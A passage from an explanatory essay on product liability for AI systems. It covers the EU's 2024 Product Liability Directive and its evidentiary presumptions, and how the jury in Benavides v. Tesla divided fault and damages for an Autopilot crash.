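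The *Fairchild* rule also addresses uncertainty that science cannot resolve. If the uncertainty exists only because a company deleted logs that would have let an investigator settle the matter by re-running the agent, a better remedy would be to hold the missing evidence against the company.

### What European courts will presume

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, does hold missing evidence against a defendant. A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and Article 10 requires the court to presume part of the case in these situations:

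| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose the evidence |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the missing point is likely |

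The last row covers technical and scientific complexity, which most claims about AI models involve. Some of this builds on earlier rulings. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's top court allowed courts to treat a pacemaker as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. That reasoning suits AI well because every copy of a model has the same flaws.

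The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the hypothetical case of the man who asked a chatbot about two medicines, the defect would be a missing safety check, and being hospitalized after taking a dangerous combination is the kind of harm typical of that defect. The court would therefore presume causation, and the company could rebut this with evidence that he had taken both medicines before he asked.

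Statistics alone may not be enough for a rebuttal. When the rates are 3 and 2 injuries per 1,000, PN lies between one third and 1, so neither party can show from these rates alone whether it is above or below one half. Under the ordinary rule, the claimant loses. If the court presumes causation and requires the company to show that the injury would probably have happened anyway, the company loses. The company could win by proving that its system never prevents the injury, which would fix PN at one third, but few companies would want to argue that their product has never protected anyone. The directive doesn't specify how strong a rebuttal has to be, which leaves room for national rules of proof.

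The new EU product liability directive covers products first placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old directive continues to apply to earlier ones. Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. AI companies often replace the model behind a product while keeping the name, so courts may have to decide when an updated chatbot becomes a new product. The new directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover the harm of having an AI wrongly reject a loan application.

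Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and they can't make its protections stronger or weaker except where it allows. It applies only to defective products. A draft from the Council of the European Union (2024) refers to a proposed AI directive with common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims based on fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who sues a hospital for careless use of an AI tool that isn't defective will therefore depend on national law.

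### Dividing the damages in Benavides v. Tesla

After the jurors in *Benavides* found that Autopilot's defects helped cause the Key Largo crash, they had to divide responsibility between Tesla and the driver, George McGee, who was reaching for his phone. They assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Under Florida's comparative fault system, each party generally pays only its own percentage of the damages, and jurors can assign a percentage to someone who isn't a defendant.

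Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensation at about $129 million. Tesla's third of this is about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and fall on Tesla alone. More than four fifths of the roughly $243 million award against Tesla therefore doesn't come from dividing the harm.

The percentages are not Shapley shares. If removing either McGee's carelessness or Autopilot's defects would have prevented the crash, the Shapley value would assign half to each. The 67 to 33 split could still come from a slightly different game, in which a safer Autopilot would have left a 34% chance of a crash. McGee's Shapley share would then be (1 + 0.34)/2, or 67%.

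The victims' share of responsibility is harder to explain with Shapley values. Naibel Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had parked beside the road, and the Tesla would have missed them if they had parked somewhere else. Adding their parking as a third necessary contributor would give each contributor a one-third share. The jury assigned the victims no responsibility, presumably because it saw nothing wrong with parking there.

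Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, whoever sets such percentages should consider both how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the harm and what that conduct was like, including whether the party knew about the risk or was indifferent to it. Two drivers whose conduct contributed equally to a crash could therefore get very different percentages if one had a sudden cramp and the other was racing. There is no formula for combining the two considerations, so nobody can work backwards from 33% to find how much Autopilot contributed.

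The comparison is even stranger because the plaintiffs relied only on strict liability, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out in a brief supporting Tesla. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product without having been careless, so the jurors were weighing a driver's bad behaviour against a defect and calling both fault.

Tesla's share should still be zero, however badly it behaved, if none of the plaintiffs' proposed changes would have made a difference. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was pressing the accelerator and no car on sale in 2019 could have stopped it. The jury had rejected that argument, and so did the trial judge, Beth Bloom, who wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal reported.

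Tesla's 33% share may also affect the punitive damages. Florida generally caps these at three times the compensation. Three times the full $129 million is far more than the $200 million punitive award, but three times Tesla's share is $128 million. Tesla argues that the lower cap applies, and also that the Constitution limits punitive damages to its share of the compensation.

| Possible result (in millions) | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
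|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $43 | $200 | $243 |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $43 | $128 | $170 |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $43 | $43 | $85 |
| Tesla's lower figure for the compensation, and no punitive damages | $23 | $0 | $23 |

The last total is well below the $60 million the plaintiffs offered to settle for before the trial, a figure Fortune (2025) reported from a court filing.

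Under the new EU directive, Tesla would owe the victims of the same crash full compensation, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, although the victim's own fault can. Tesla could then try to recover part of the money from McGee under national law. The percentages would matter only between Tesla and McGee, so the victims wouldn't lose money if McGee couldn't pay. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

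European rules might also have changed how the plaintiffs proved their case. According to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved them, and the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025. Tesla had argued in its motion that the court had earlier found no bad faith over the data. Under Article 10, if a company fails to disclose such data when a court requires it, the court presumes that the car was defective.

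In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the baseline behind the whole verdict. It notes that the plaintiffs claimed Autopilot made certain features necessary in this car, namely limits on where drivers can use automation, cameras that watch the driver, and brakes that respond to obstacles outside the lane, but never claimed that every car needs them. Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by leaving Autopilot out, even if the system prevents more deaths than it causes. That is a drawback of comparing a system only with a safer version of itself. But comparing it only with its absence would excuse any defect, however cheap to fix, in a product that does more good than harm overall.

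The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court considering Tesla's appeal, to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share.
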